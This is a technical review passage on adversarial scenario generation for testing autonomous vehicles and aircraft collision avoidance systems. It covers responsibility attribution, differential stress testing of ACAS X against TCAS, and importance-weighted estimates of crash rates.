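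*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2026) combines a reference driver with a trained adversary in a method called CARS. At each time step, a classifier scores the surrounding vehicles by their motion relative to the tested car, and the most threatening one becomes the adversary. To prevent constant switching, a new vehicle takes over only after it has ranked first for five steps in a row. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic then drives the adversary. The researchers fine-tuned this model by reinforcement learning against one planner.

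The paper describes the generation as aware of responsibility, but the reward for the adversary contains no term for it:

R = w₁R_progress + w₂R_proximity + w₃R_closing + R_hit − λ_time.

The first three terms reward the adversary for approaching the tested car lengthwise, for being close to it sideways and for closing the sideways gap. R_hit is a bonus for a collision, and λ_time is a penalty for taking long. The adversary therefore learns to hit the tested car, whether or not the car could have avoided it. The researchers assess responsibility afterwards by replaying the adversary's path with a reference driver controlling the tested car's speed.

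The main reference driver in CARS, FSM, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. It avoided 362 of the 408 collisions, which is the headline attribution rate of 88.7%. In 129 of those 362, comfortable braking would have been enough. These figures are informative about the planner's mistakes, but they are shares of the collisions, not of the scenarios the planner faced.

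The choice of reference driver can change the result considerably. The researchers also used CC-JP, a model from Japan's car manufacturers' association, and RSS, based on formulas for safe distances. They applied all three to collisions from CARS and three other generators, including a simplified imitation of CAT from Section 4. The table gives the percentage of each generator's collisions that each reference driver avoided.

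| Generator | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
| SafeSim | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| Imitation of CAT | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 |
| STRIVE | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

RSS avoided the most collisions from CARS and the fewest from the imitation of CAT, while CC-JP did the reverse, so none of the three models is consistently stricter than the others. Two cars that tend to have different kinds of collision could therefore swap ranks when a tester switches reference drivers. All three models avoided 73.8% of the CARS collisions and none avoided 2.2%, so they disagree on about a quarter.

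STRIVE's figures are low compared with the 82% to 87% of collisions for which Rempe and colleagues found a way out. Part of the difference may come from the two studies attacking different planners, but they also defined "avoidable" differently. STRIVE's search allows steering and uses knowledge of the future, whereas FSM allows only braking, and only once it has detected a danger. Whether most or few of a generator's collisions count as avoidable can therefore depend on the definition.

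The CARS replay also favours the reference driver. The adversary responded to the tested planner's movements, but the reference driver faces only a recording of it. If the reference driver brakes early, the recorded adversary may pass in front of it, just as the stored attacks in Section 1 missed a car that drove differently. Some collisions that count as avoidable might have happened to the reference driver too if the adversary could have responded.

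The reference driver is not fully independent of the tested car either. It follows the path that the planner drove, so if the planner steered into trouble, the reference driver does too, and its crash can then excuse the planner. The replay also calculates its speed as

v(t) = max(0, v_planner(t) − Δv(t)),

where Δv is the total speed the reference driver has taken off by braking. It therefore gets the benefit of the planner's braking as well as its own. If the planner was already braking at 4 metres per second squared, the replayed car can slow down at up to 10, well beyond the model's limit of 6. A planner that brakes hard but too late could have more collisions attributed to it than one that never brakes.

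### The same adversary with a different planner

As Section 1 mentioned, the attribution rate hardly changed when the CARS researchers replaced the planner but kept the adversary. They conclude that CARS does not depend on the architecture of the planner used in training. The supplement gives the number of attributable collisions for each planner, from which one can work out the total:

| Tested planner | Attributable (%) | Attributable collisions | All collisions (calculated) |
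|---|---|---|---|
| Planner used in training | 88.7 | 362 | 408 |
| Simplified version | 87.8 | 158 | 180 |
| CTG, a different architecture | 86.0 | 271 | 315 |

The paper does not state whether the three planners drove the same number of runs. If they did, the simplified version had 56% fewer attributable collisions than the planner used in training, and CTG had 25% fewer. The attribution rate does not show these reductions because attributable collisions and all collisions fall together.

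The drop could mean that the adversary learned tactics specific to the planner it was trained against, or just that this planner drives worse than the other two. The counts are not enough to tell which, because the adversary was trained against only one planner. Training a second adversary against CTG, with the same effort, and running it against all three planners would help distinguish the two explanations.

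### Scenarios written from a specification

A tester can also design scenarios from a description of the danger, rather than to make a particular car fail. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write each scenario as a set of timed conditions. For example, the vehicle ahead must brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, and a car that did not react would hit it. A language model can draft these conditions from a plain-language description, and a program checks the draft for errors.

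Each condition has a role that determines which one vehicle it may move. The generator starts from an existing traffic scene, called the seed, and makes the smallest change to the attacker's path that meets the attack conditions. The tested car stays on its original path during this step. The generator then works out when the attack became noticeable, adds a reaction delay of 0.6 seconds, and lets the tested car leave its path to avoid a collision only after that delay.

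The roles prevent the response from undoing the attack. When every condition could move both vehicles, the share of attempts that produced a valid scenario fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the tested car safe was to move the attacker out of the way.

The reaction delay removes one weakness of STRIVE's search, since the car can't begin to escape before the attack is visible. But the generated response still depends on knowing the attacker's later path. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried a simple response in which the car brakes in its lane after the delay. The car avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios they checked, and never needed to brake harder than 2 metres per second squared, which is half of what FSM treats as comfortable braking.

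They then ran planners on 100 avoidable scenarios from each of two datasets, and on the seeds of those scenarios. A planner failed if it caused a collision or left the drivable area. The reactive planner, a conventional one used as a reference, completed 99 of its 100 scenarios.

| Dataset | Planner | Failures on seeds (%) | Failures on generated scenarios (%) | Increase in points (95% interval) |
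|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0 | 6 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2 | 17 | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3 | 13 | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4 | 18 | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1 | 8 | 7 (2 to 12) |

The comparison with the seeds shows that the attacks caused most of the failures, and the avoidability check shows that the planners could have done better. Seven of the reactive planner's eight failures were at-fault collisions with the attacker that the simple braking response avoided. The reactive planner's 8% is not directly comparable with the two learned planners' results, because it ran in a different simulation framework.

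The increases are not a measure of quality either. In the notation of Section 1, with 0 standing for the seeds, the increase for planner A is

F(s, A) − F(0, A) = [d(s) − d(0)] + [i(s, A) − i(0, A)].

The planner's general weakness, w(A), cancels, so two planners' increases differ only in the interaction. This term combines how well each planner handles this kind of emergency with how closely the attacks happen to fit that planner.

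### Did the specification remove the source system?

Even if a specification doesn't mention any planner, the attacker still needs a path to attack. On nuScenes, that path came from CTG++, a traffic model that was not among the tested planners. On CommonRoad, it was the plan of Diffusion Planner, which Zeng and colleagues then tested. Diffusion Planner was therefore a source system for the CommonRoad half of the experiment.

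The planner's role in generating the scenarios could have biased the CommonRoad results in two directions. The attacks blocked the route it had planned, which should raise its failure rate. But the researchers had dropped the 37% of scenes in which its original plan collided or left the road, which should lower its failure rate on both the seeds and the generated scenarios.

Some other results from the paper allow a rough check. The researchers repeated the CommonRoad test with attacks aimed at the plan of a different, sampling-based planner. The two learned planners then failed 7 and 18 points more often than on the seeds, presumably in the paper's usual order of Diffusion Planner first. The gap between their increases is:

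| Path the attacker aimed at | Flow Planner's increase minus Diffusion Planner's (points) |
|---|---|
| CTG++ (nuScenes) | 10 |
| Sampling-based planner (CommonRoad) | 11 |
| Diffusion Planner (CommonRoad) | 5 |

Diffusion Planner's advantage is about half as large when the attacks are aimed at its own plan. Being the source system may therefore have reduced its advantage by 5 or 6 points, even though every scenario was avoidable. However, the intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the two CommonRoad tests used different sets of scenes. Diffusion Planner did better in all three cases, so the choice among them does not change the ranking of these two planners.

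The severity set in the specification has more effect on the size of the gap between planners. Zeng and colleagues made some braking scenarios harder by requiring that a car that had not yet reacted would have to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop behind the attacker. On 64 nuScenes cases, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42%, while Diffusion Planner's rose from 8% to 11%, so the gap between them grew from 5 percentage points to 31. Both versions of the scenarios passed the avoidability check, which limits how hard a scenario can be but lets the tester choose any difficulty below that limit.

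### Avoidable tests that still favour one car

If a tester keeps scenarios because car A fails them, removing the unavoidable ones doesn't make the rest fair to A, and can even widen the gap between A and another car. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 scenarios are unavoidable, so cars A and B both crash in them. The cars are equally good, and each crashes in 90 of the other 900, with 30 of those crashes in common. A search that finds all of A's failures keeps 190 scenarios. A crashes in all of them and B in 130, or 68%. After the tester removes the 100 unavoidable scenarios, A crashes in all of the remaining 90 and B in 30, or 33%. The gap has grown from 32 points to 67 because the filter removed 100 tests that both cars failed.

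The *AdvSim* experiment in Section 2 shows this bias in real measurements. In every scenario, the tested car could have avoided a collision by following the human driver's recorded path, yet the four systems had own-scenario excesses of 8 to 20 points.

STRIVE shows how a test can be tailored to one planner even when the collision is avoidable. The rule-based planner that Rempe and colleagues attacked could not change lanes, and the search exploited this, often by sending a vehicle at it head-on. Some of these scenarios had a solution, which a planner able to leave its lane might have found easily. The scenarios are useful for finding the first planner's faults, but not for ranking the two planners.

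Zeng and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in a separate experiment, in which they retrained Diffusion Planner on generated scenarios. They built the test set from avoidable scenarios in which either the published planner or a version retrained without generated scenarios had crashed or come within 4.6 metres of the attacker. That retrained version was also in the final comparison, so it was tested partly on scenarios selected because it had done badly in them, as in Section 3. It failed 36.8% of the test scenarios, compared with 34.0% for the version trained on generated scenarios. Some of that 2.8-point difference may come from the selection. A version trained on the unaltered seeds, which was not used to select the test scenarios, failed 40.5%. The 6.5-point gap between this version and the one trained on generated scenarios is better evidence that the attacks themselves were useful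 for training.

Testers could make the comparison sounder by taking stored attacks aimed at a driver outside the comparison, as suggested in Section 4, and keeping only the avoidable ones. The score would be the number of avoidable failures divided by the number of scenarios faced. If the ranking changed with the reference driver, testers would have to report that too.

A score based only on how cars handle a conflict gives no credit for avoiding one. Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, in *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, encountered this problem when they tested Waymo's car with standard test-track procedures for driver-assistance systems. In one test, a child-sized dummy moves out from behind parked cars. Waymo's car detected the dummy before it was hidden and slowed down early, so the intended emergency never happened. The researchers, who work for Waymo, added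 more parked vehicles, blocked the gaps underneath them and removed a nearby junction from the car's map. They also made a cut-in test harder by reducing the distance from 7.5 metres to 3.

The car avoided a collision in every run, including the modified ones. But the modified tests lose information that matters for a comparison, because slowing down early is part of driving well. They are also no longer neutral, because Waymo's engineers placed the obstacles to hide the dummy from one particular car's sensors. A competitor with sensors in different places might still see the dummy, or might never have needed the extra obstacles.

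## Searching for scenarios that separate two aircraft collision avoidance systems

A tester can compare two systems by running both during the search and looking for scenarios in which one fails and the other does not. Researchers developed this method to compare two aircraft collision avoidance systems. A search for only one system's failures does not test how the other would do in the same scenarios.

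Large airliners and cargo aircraft in the United States and many other countries must carry a collision avoidance system. The established system is TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), and its successor is ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). Both track nearby aircraft and issue an advisory some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, telling the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The systems on two aircraft exchange messages so that they do not send both pilots the same way. A failure here means a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

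### Looking for the most likely failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) applies a search method called adaptive stress testing to an early version of ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in general form. The method looks for the most likely failure, because a test agent that is free to choose any disturbance can nearly always cause some failure (Section 5).

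The method treats a test as a sequence of decisions. At each step the test agent chooses a disturbance x, the simulator moves from its current state s to the next, and the test agent receives a reward. In the aircraft tests a step lasts one second, and the disturbances are the pilots' own manoeuvres, such as turns. A statistical model built from radar records gives the probability density p(x | s) of each disturbance. The total reward for a run is

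G = Σ log p(x | s) + R_E if the run ends in a failure, or

G = Σ log p(x | s) − d if it does not,

where R_E is a fixed bonus and d is the miss distance (Section 1). If the bonus is large enough, any failure scores higher than any near miss. Among failures, the most likely one scores highest, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

Lee and colleagues received both collision avoidance systems as compiled programs, whose internal state they could not read. Their test agent therefore chooses a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random draws for the next second. Replaying a sequence of seeds from the start returns the simulation to exactly the same state.

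A version of Monte Carlo tree search chooses the seeds. It builds a tree in which each point stands for the seeds used so far, and repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the root, it decides at each point whether to try a new seed or reuse an old one. After N visits to a point, it adds a new seed if it has tried fewer than kN^α there. With the researchers' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, that allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Otherwise it picks the old seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average reward that followed that seed, n is the number of times the search has used it, and c controls how strongly the search favours seeds it has rarely tried.
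2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds the point and finishes the run with random seeds.
3. It uses the run's reward to update Q for every seed along the path, and stores the run if it is the best so far.

### Three ways to look for a difference

Lee and colleagues describe three designs for finding scenarios in which system A fails and system B does not. In the first, the tester draws random scenarios, runs both systems on all of them and keeps those that only A fails. In the second, the tester searches for failures of A, replays them on B and keeps those that B survives. The third, which they call differential adaptive stress testing, runs A and B together and searches directly for scenarios that only A fails.

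Only the common random set, of the three, gives failure rates without further correction, but it may contain few of the cases the tester is looking for. In a separate test of a single system, Lee and colleagues gave tree search and random sampling the same computing time. Tree search found more NMACs as that time increased, while random sampling found none.

Replay uses a directed search, but the search doesn't take B into account. Suppose a starting position can lead to two failures of A, and B also fails in the likelier one but not in the other. The search returns the likelier failure, and the tester discards it when replay shows that B fails too, so the tester never finds the scenario that separates the systems. Replay also can't find scenarios in which only B fails, since every scenario it uses is a failure of A.

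Replay also gives a misleading score. Suppose that in a million natural encounters A fails 100 times and B fails 125 times, and that both fail in 60 of those encounters. A is safer, but if both are tested on A's failures, A fails 100% of them and B only 60%. On B's failures, the rates are 48% for A and 100% for B. Whichever system supplied the failures looks worse, as in the *AdvSim* experiment.

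Replaying in both directions could in principle correct this. The ratio of 60% to 48% is 1.25, which is also the ratio of B's failure rate to A's. This is no accident, because

P(B fails | A fails) / P(A fails | B fails) = P(B fails) / P(A fails).

However, the identity requires failures to appear in their natural proportions, and a search that returns the most likely failure from each starting position does not preserve those proportions.

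### The reward for a joint search

In the joint search, one simulator contains A and an otherwise identical one contains B. Both receive the same seed at every step. The reward is

R = R_E · 1[A fails] − d_A · 1[A survives] − R_E · 1[B fails] + d_B · 1[B survives] + log p_A + log p_B,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first four terms apply once, when the simulator concerned finishes its run. The likelihood terms apply at the steps before that. The search algorithm needs no changes, since it can treat the two simulators as a single larger one. Leaving likelihood aside, the possible outcomes earn:

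| A | B | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | R_E + d_B |
| Survives | Survives | d_B − d_A |
| Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Survives | Fails | −R_E − d_A |

The search gets no reward when both systems fail, so it does not settle on scenarios that defeat both. The reward is larger when B escapes by a wide margin, which favours clear differences over narrow ones. But the reward is biased by design, because exchanging A and B reverses the sign of every entry in the table. A search in this direction alone collects evidence only against A, even if A is far safer.

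The same seeds produce the same disturbances in both simulators only while the two systems behave alike. Once the advisories differ, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed may make their pilots turn differently. This avoids the problem of a stored attack that misses any car that brakes early (Section 1), but B may now survive by luck, because its pilots happened to turn away. A search through thousands of runs will tend to select such cases. Rerunning B many times with fresh seeds, from the moment the advisories diverged, would show how often it escapes.

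### ACAS X against TCAS

The original experiment, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, searched only for encounters in which a prototype of ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds. This was sensible because ACAS X was about to replace TCAS, and a new system can be safer overall and still bring new dangers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* added the search for encounters in which TCAS fails and ACAS X succeeds.

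Each search began with two aircraft that were likely to come close to each other, with positions, speeds and headings taken from the radar-based model. Both aircraft carried the same collision avoidance system. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed every advisory perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later ones. The test agent influenced how the aircraft flew before an advisory, and their turns and airspeed throughout.

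Each search covered up to 50 seconds of flight and ran 3,000 simulated encounters from one starting position, which took three hours on one processor. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions in each direction, using about 8,100 processor-hours for each, and kept the ten best runs from each search.

| System meant to fail | System meant to survive | Runs kept | Runs with an NMAC | Starting positions they came from |
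|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

In one of the ACAS X failures, the aircraft are closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both pilots to level off, but they can't respond in time and the aircraft cross in altitude. ACAS X then strengthens its advisories in the same directions as before, which now brings the aircraft back together. With TCAS in the same encounter, no advisory is issued and the aircraft pass safely. In another failure, one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS avoids the NMAC by warning both pilots earlier. Lee and colleagues connect the first failure with a deliberate trade-off in ACAS X, which alerts later to give fewer unnecessary warnings but can perform worse as a result when aircraft climb or descend fast.

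The TCAS failures are different. In one, two aircraft meet almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross in altitude, so obeying brings them closer. It then reverses the advisories, but the pilots respond late, so the aircraft cross twice more and the third crossing ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). ACAS X gives its advisories slightly earlier and does not change them. The researchers suggest that its better method of estimating the other aircraft's vertical speed may explain this.

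These examples are the most useful product of the joint search because they show that each system can fail where the other succeeds, and they give engineers specific sequences of advisories to examine. The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X developers and judged all the ACAS X cases to be rare in real operations.

### What the counts can support

Lee and colleagues call it reassuring that the search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, since ACAS X also does better in studies with random encounters. But the 39% figure counts runs, and up to ten runs can come from one starting position and may be small variations on the same failure. It is better to count starting positions, which gives a wider gap of 22 for TCAS to 10 for ACAS X. If the two systems were equally likely to yield a failure, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twenty.

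Equal budgets make these counts comparable only if both searches find the same share of the positions that could lead to a failure. If the search found 60% of these positions for TCAS-only failures but 30% for ACAS X-only failures, the true numbers would be about 37 and 33. Lee and colleagues point out that finding no NMAC in a single-system search does not show that none exists. Running both searches for longer would show whether the counts had levelled off.

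The search in one direction may also have been handicapped. The conference paper describes an extra penalty for runs in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory. The ACAS X team already knew about that kind of failure and wanted to find others. It is unclear whether the TCAS search used the same penalty. Even if it did, the ACAS X team's prior knowledge would have determined which failures were penalised for both systems.

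Counting also treats every failure as equally important. The published ACAS X examples have probability densities from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, while the most likely TCAS example has a density of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹. Weighted by density, the most likely ACAS X failure would outweigh all the published TCAS failures together. These are a few chosen examples, and densities are not probabilities, so this is no evidence that TCAS is safer. But it does show that a count of failures is a poor measure of risk. Estimating a failure rate from search results requires importance weights.

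Random encounters provide the missing rates. Lee and colleagues quote results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained by running both systems on three common sets. The rates below are NMACs per 100,000 encounters:

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the radar-based model) | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 |

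ACAS X has the lower rate on all three sets, by 17% to 54%. This is the evidence that it is safer, and none of it came from an adversarial search.

The joint search is nevertheless aimed at the cases that decide the ranking. Failures shared by both systems cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

P(A fails) − P(B fails) = P(only A fails) − P(only B fails).

In the invented example above, only A fails in 40 encounters and only B fails in 65. A search only for A's failures would find some of the 40 and none of the 65. Even a perfect search in both directions would give a ratio of 65 to 40, or 1.6, although B fails only 1.25 times as often as A. The 39% in the aircraft experiment therefore doesn't measure how much more often TCAS fails.

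It is also unclear whether joint search beats replay in practice. Lee and colleagues argue that it should, but they report no experiment comparing the two. In their search for failures of ACAS X alone, 18 of 100 starting positions led to an NMAC. At that rate, 2,700 positions would produce nearly 500 failures that could be replayed with TCAS. If TCAS avoided an NMAC in just one in fifty of those, replay would match the ten positions that the joint search found. This estimate is rough, because the single-system search used an older version of ACAS X and fewer runs per position, but it suggests that replay, which needs no second simulator during the search, is worth testing.

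### Comparing successive versions

Developers face the same problem whenever they update a system and want to know what has changed. They can start by replaying the old version's failures on the new one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) improves on this for driving software by extracting the cause of a known failure and generating a set of variants with the same cause. Developers can run these after an update to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. The set is harder to pass by accident than a single stored scenario. But because all the variants are based on a failure of the old version, they are not designed to find faults that the update introduced.

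Changing one part of a system can cause new faults far from that part. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, notes that conventional methods for retesting software assume that changes have local effects, and that this assumption fails for autonomous systems.

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, therefore search with both versions running. They compared the published version of InterFuser, a driving system that uses cameras and LiDAR, with one they had retrained on additional data. It is often hard to say exactly how a car ought to drive in a given scene, so they tested whether its behaviour changes in the right direction when the scene changes. If rain starts or a pedestrian appears ahead, for instance, the car should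 slow down. With E as the extent to which a version breaks such a rule, the search maximises

|max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|.

The absolute value makes the objective neutral, since a scenario in which only the old version breaks the rule scores the same as one in which only the new version does.

The search evolves two populations, one of original scenes and one of changes to them. It combines members of the two, runs both versions on each combination, and scores every scene or change by the best combination it belongs to. In one resulting scenario, the original InterFuser stops for a pedestrian on a crossing in the rain, while the retrained version keeps its speed and passes close by. Over ten runs of 500 simulations each, the average difference between versions was 1.55 with this search, 1.01 with an ordinary genetic algorithm and 1.11 with random search. These comparisons support the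 search algorithm but don't test joint search against replay.

A neutral objective does not guarantee a balanced sample. If the search finds a severe weakness in one version early, it may spend much of its budget on related scenarios. The method counters this by keeping a varied archive, but the number of scenarios that favour each version would still depend on which scenarios the search explored. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use the results to describe when the update helped or hurt. For example, the retrained version tended to do worse when pedestrians ahead were very close and moving, and better when driving slowly in the dark.

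The largest differences also came from less familiar situations. Starting the search from recorded scenes and penalising departures from them brought the test cases 47% closer to the recordings, but reduced the average difference between versions by 35%.

Some apparent differences were noise. Of 412 differences that exceeded the researchers' threshold on a first run, 53 fell below it or proved invalid when the researchers repeated the simulation and took the median. A tester who ran each version once would have reported those 53, about 13%, as effects of the update. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares versions of learned world models on a fixed set of tests, likewise treats a newly failing test as a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

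A neutral search can also help people judge which version is better. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, took three versions of a robot, saved as it learned to move through crowds, and searched for scenes in which two of them acted differently and ended up far apart. The 40 people in their study picked the better version in 95% of pairs after watching these scenes, and in 54% after watching randomly generated ones. When they ranked all three versions, 65% got the order right with the contrasting scenes and 30% with the random ones.

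The snapshots differed clearly in quality, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5, and the better robot evidently looked better in most of the scenes where the two behaved differently. This might not hold for two robots of similar quality. If the stronger one handled a single unusual scene badly, the search could select that scene, and viewers would confidently choose the wrong robot.

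## Reweighting adversarial traffic to natural driving

The aircraft searches in Section 6 could not show how often the failures they found would happen in ordinary flight. Importance weights can estimate those rates by counting a crash for less when the test made its cause more common. Researchers at the University of Michigan have built driving tests this way. Their simulated traffic is adversarial, but the final score estimates the natural crash rate, one of the three estimands in Section 1.

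In the *AdvSim* matrix, tuning the tests to one car changed the failure rates. With weighting, tuning a test to car A doesn't change the expected rates, but when the same test is used on car B, B's estimate can be far less precise than A's, and in bad cases the test misses B's crashes altogether.

### The weighted estimate

Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does during a test run, p(x) for its natural probability, and r(x) for the chance that the tested car then crashes. The natural crash rate is

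μ = Σ p(x) r(x),

summed over everything the traffic might do. An adversarial test draws its runs from a different distribution, q. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · r(x).

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight W(x). The right-hand side is now an average over runs drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it from n such runs:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) yᵢ,

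where yᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this estimate is the natural crash rate, whichever q the tester chose.

The only condition is that q(x) must be positive wherever p(x) r(x) is positive. This means that every event that occurs naturally and can cause a crash must have some chance of appearing in the test, but harmless events can be left out.

Because r(x) depends on the car, a test can meet this condition for A and break it for B. The most efficient test also depends on the car. It is q*(x) = p(x) r(x) / μ, which samples events in proportion to how often they naturally lead to a crash. Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022) note in *Transfer Importance Sampling* that a single run from q* could give the exact rate. Nobody can build this test, since it requires knowing μ in advance. But a test perfectly tuned to A would contain only events in which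 A can crash, so it would give a crash rate of zero to any car that crashes only in other events.

### A test tuned to one of two cars

Suppose cut-ins and hard braking by other vehicles each have a natural probability of 0.001 per run. Car A crashes in 10% of cut-ins and car B in 10% of hard-braking events, and neither crashes otherwise. A tester tunes the traffic against car A, so that a cut-in occurs with probability 0.9 and hard braking with probability 0.01.

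| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Event in which it crashes | Cut-in | Hard braking |
| Natural probability of the event | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability in the test | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Raw crash rate | 9% | 0.1% |
| Weight of each crash | 1/900 | 1/10 |
| Weighted crash rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 runs | 90 | 1 |

The raw rates make A look 90 times worse, although the cars are equally safe in natural traffic. The weights remove the whole difference.

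Reweighting can't give B more data, however. In 1,000 runs, A's estimate is based on about 90 crashes and has a standard error of about 10%. B's is based on about one crash, and its standard error is as large as the rate. B has a 37% chance of not crashing at all, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance of crashing at least twice, which makes it look at least about twice as dangerous as A. B would need roughly 100,000 runs to match A's precision.

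If the test never produces hard braking, B's estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, however many runs the tester adds. Checking whether the importance weights average 1 over all runs would not reveal the problem, because hard braking makes up only a thousandth of natural traffic and the weights would still average 0.999. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that rare failures can lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

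A test designed for both cars avoids most of this problem. If cut-ins and hard braking each had a probability of 0.45, both cars would crash about 45 times in 1,000 runs. A's standard error would rise only from 10% to 15%, and B's would fall from 100% to 15%.

### Why only critical moments change

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, first built a simulation of ordinary highway driving from recordings made in Michigan. They sorted the recordings into six situations, such as following another car or cutting in. For each situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration). Once a second, every simulated vehicle chooses a manoeuvre at random, using these frequencies as the probabilities.

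The adversarial version alters a few of those draws. At each step it calculates the criticality of every manoeuvre open to a nearby vehicle, which is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. A cut-in with a natural probability of 0.001 and a 10% chance of a crash has a criticality of 0.0001. Gentle braking that can't cause a crash has a criticality of zero, however common it is. The vehicle with the highest total criticality becomes the attacker for that step, provided the total exceeds a threshold. It chooses manoeuvre u in traffic situation s with probability

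q(u | s) = ε p(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u | s) / C(s),

where V is the manoeuvre's criticality and C is the sum of V over all the attacker's manoeuvres. With probability ε the attacker simply drives naturally. This keeps every naturally possible manoeuvre possible in the test, which satisfies the condition on q.

The weight of a whole run is the product of p(u | s) / q(u | s) over the altered decisions. Everything else, including the tested car's behaviour, has the same probability in both kinds of traffic and cancels. The tester can therefore calculate the weight without access to the car's program, and the traffic can react to whatever the car does. Two cars may meet quite different attacks and still get estimates of the same quantity. The scenario generators in Section 4 also created different attacks for each policy, but they had no weights to make the results comparable.

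Altering every decision would satisfy the same condition but make the estimate useless, because the weights multiply. Suppose each altered decision raises the average squared weight, and roughly the number of runs the tester needs, by 10%. Two altered decisions would then raise the average squared weight by 21%, and 95 would raise it more than 8,000-fold. These counts are realistic, because the frequencies that Feng, Yan and colleagues report for one of their cars imply that nearby vehicles make about 95 decisions in a 400-metre test and that the environment alters fewer than two of them. For the two cars they tested, it altered 1.7% and 1.5% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres respectively.

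Changing only a few decisions loses little if those decisions determine whether a crash happens. The researchers support this assumption with US data from 2018, when about 91.5% of traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

### Two cars in the Michigan environment

Feng, Yan and colleagues tested two cars. One was rule-based and combined the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL, a formula for lane changes, while the other was trained by deep reinforcement learning. They continued each test until the estimated crash rate was uncertain by about 30% in either direction.

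| | Rule-based car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
| Runs needed in natural traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Runs needed in adversarial traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | about 500-fold | about 6,000-fold |

The learned car crashed in 4.6% of its adversarial runs. Its estimated miles per crash imply a natural rate of about one crash in 6 million runs of the same length, so the unweighted rate is nearly 300,000 times too high. After weighting, the rates for all five crash types agreed with those from natural traffic, within the precision of the test.

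A test can evidently be much more efficient for one car than for another. The researchers had built both cars, but they treated them as black boxes and used a surrogate to calculate criticality. Like the rule-based car, the surrogate was based on the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, yet the reduction was twelve times greater for the learned car. Of the three values of ε tried, 0.5 required the fewest runs for the rule-based car and 0.3 for the learned one. Two cars tested with the same number of runs can therefore have very different margins of error.

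A 30% margin is enough to separate these two cars, whose crash rates differ by a factor of three, but not two versions of a car whose rates differ by 10%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it from 30% to 3% takes about 100 times as many runs. Arief and colleagues make a related point about methods that estimate only an upper limit on risk. Prototypes often perform almost equally well, and comparing their upper limits is much less informative than comparing their rates, since the car with the higher limit may have the lower rate.

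### Training the traffic

The 2021 environment used formulas to decide how strongly to favour dangerous manoeuvres. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to set the probability of those manoeuvres instead.

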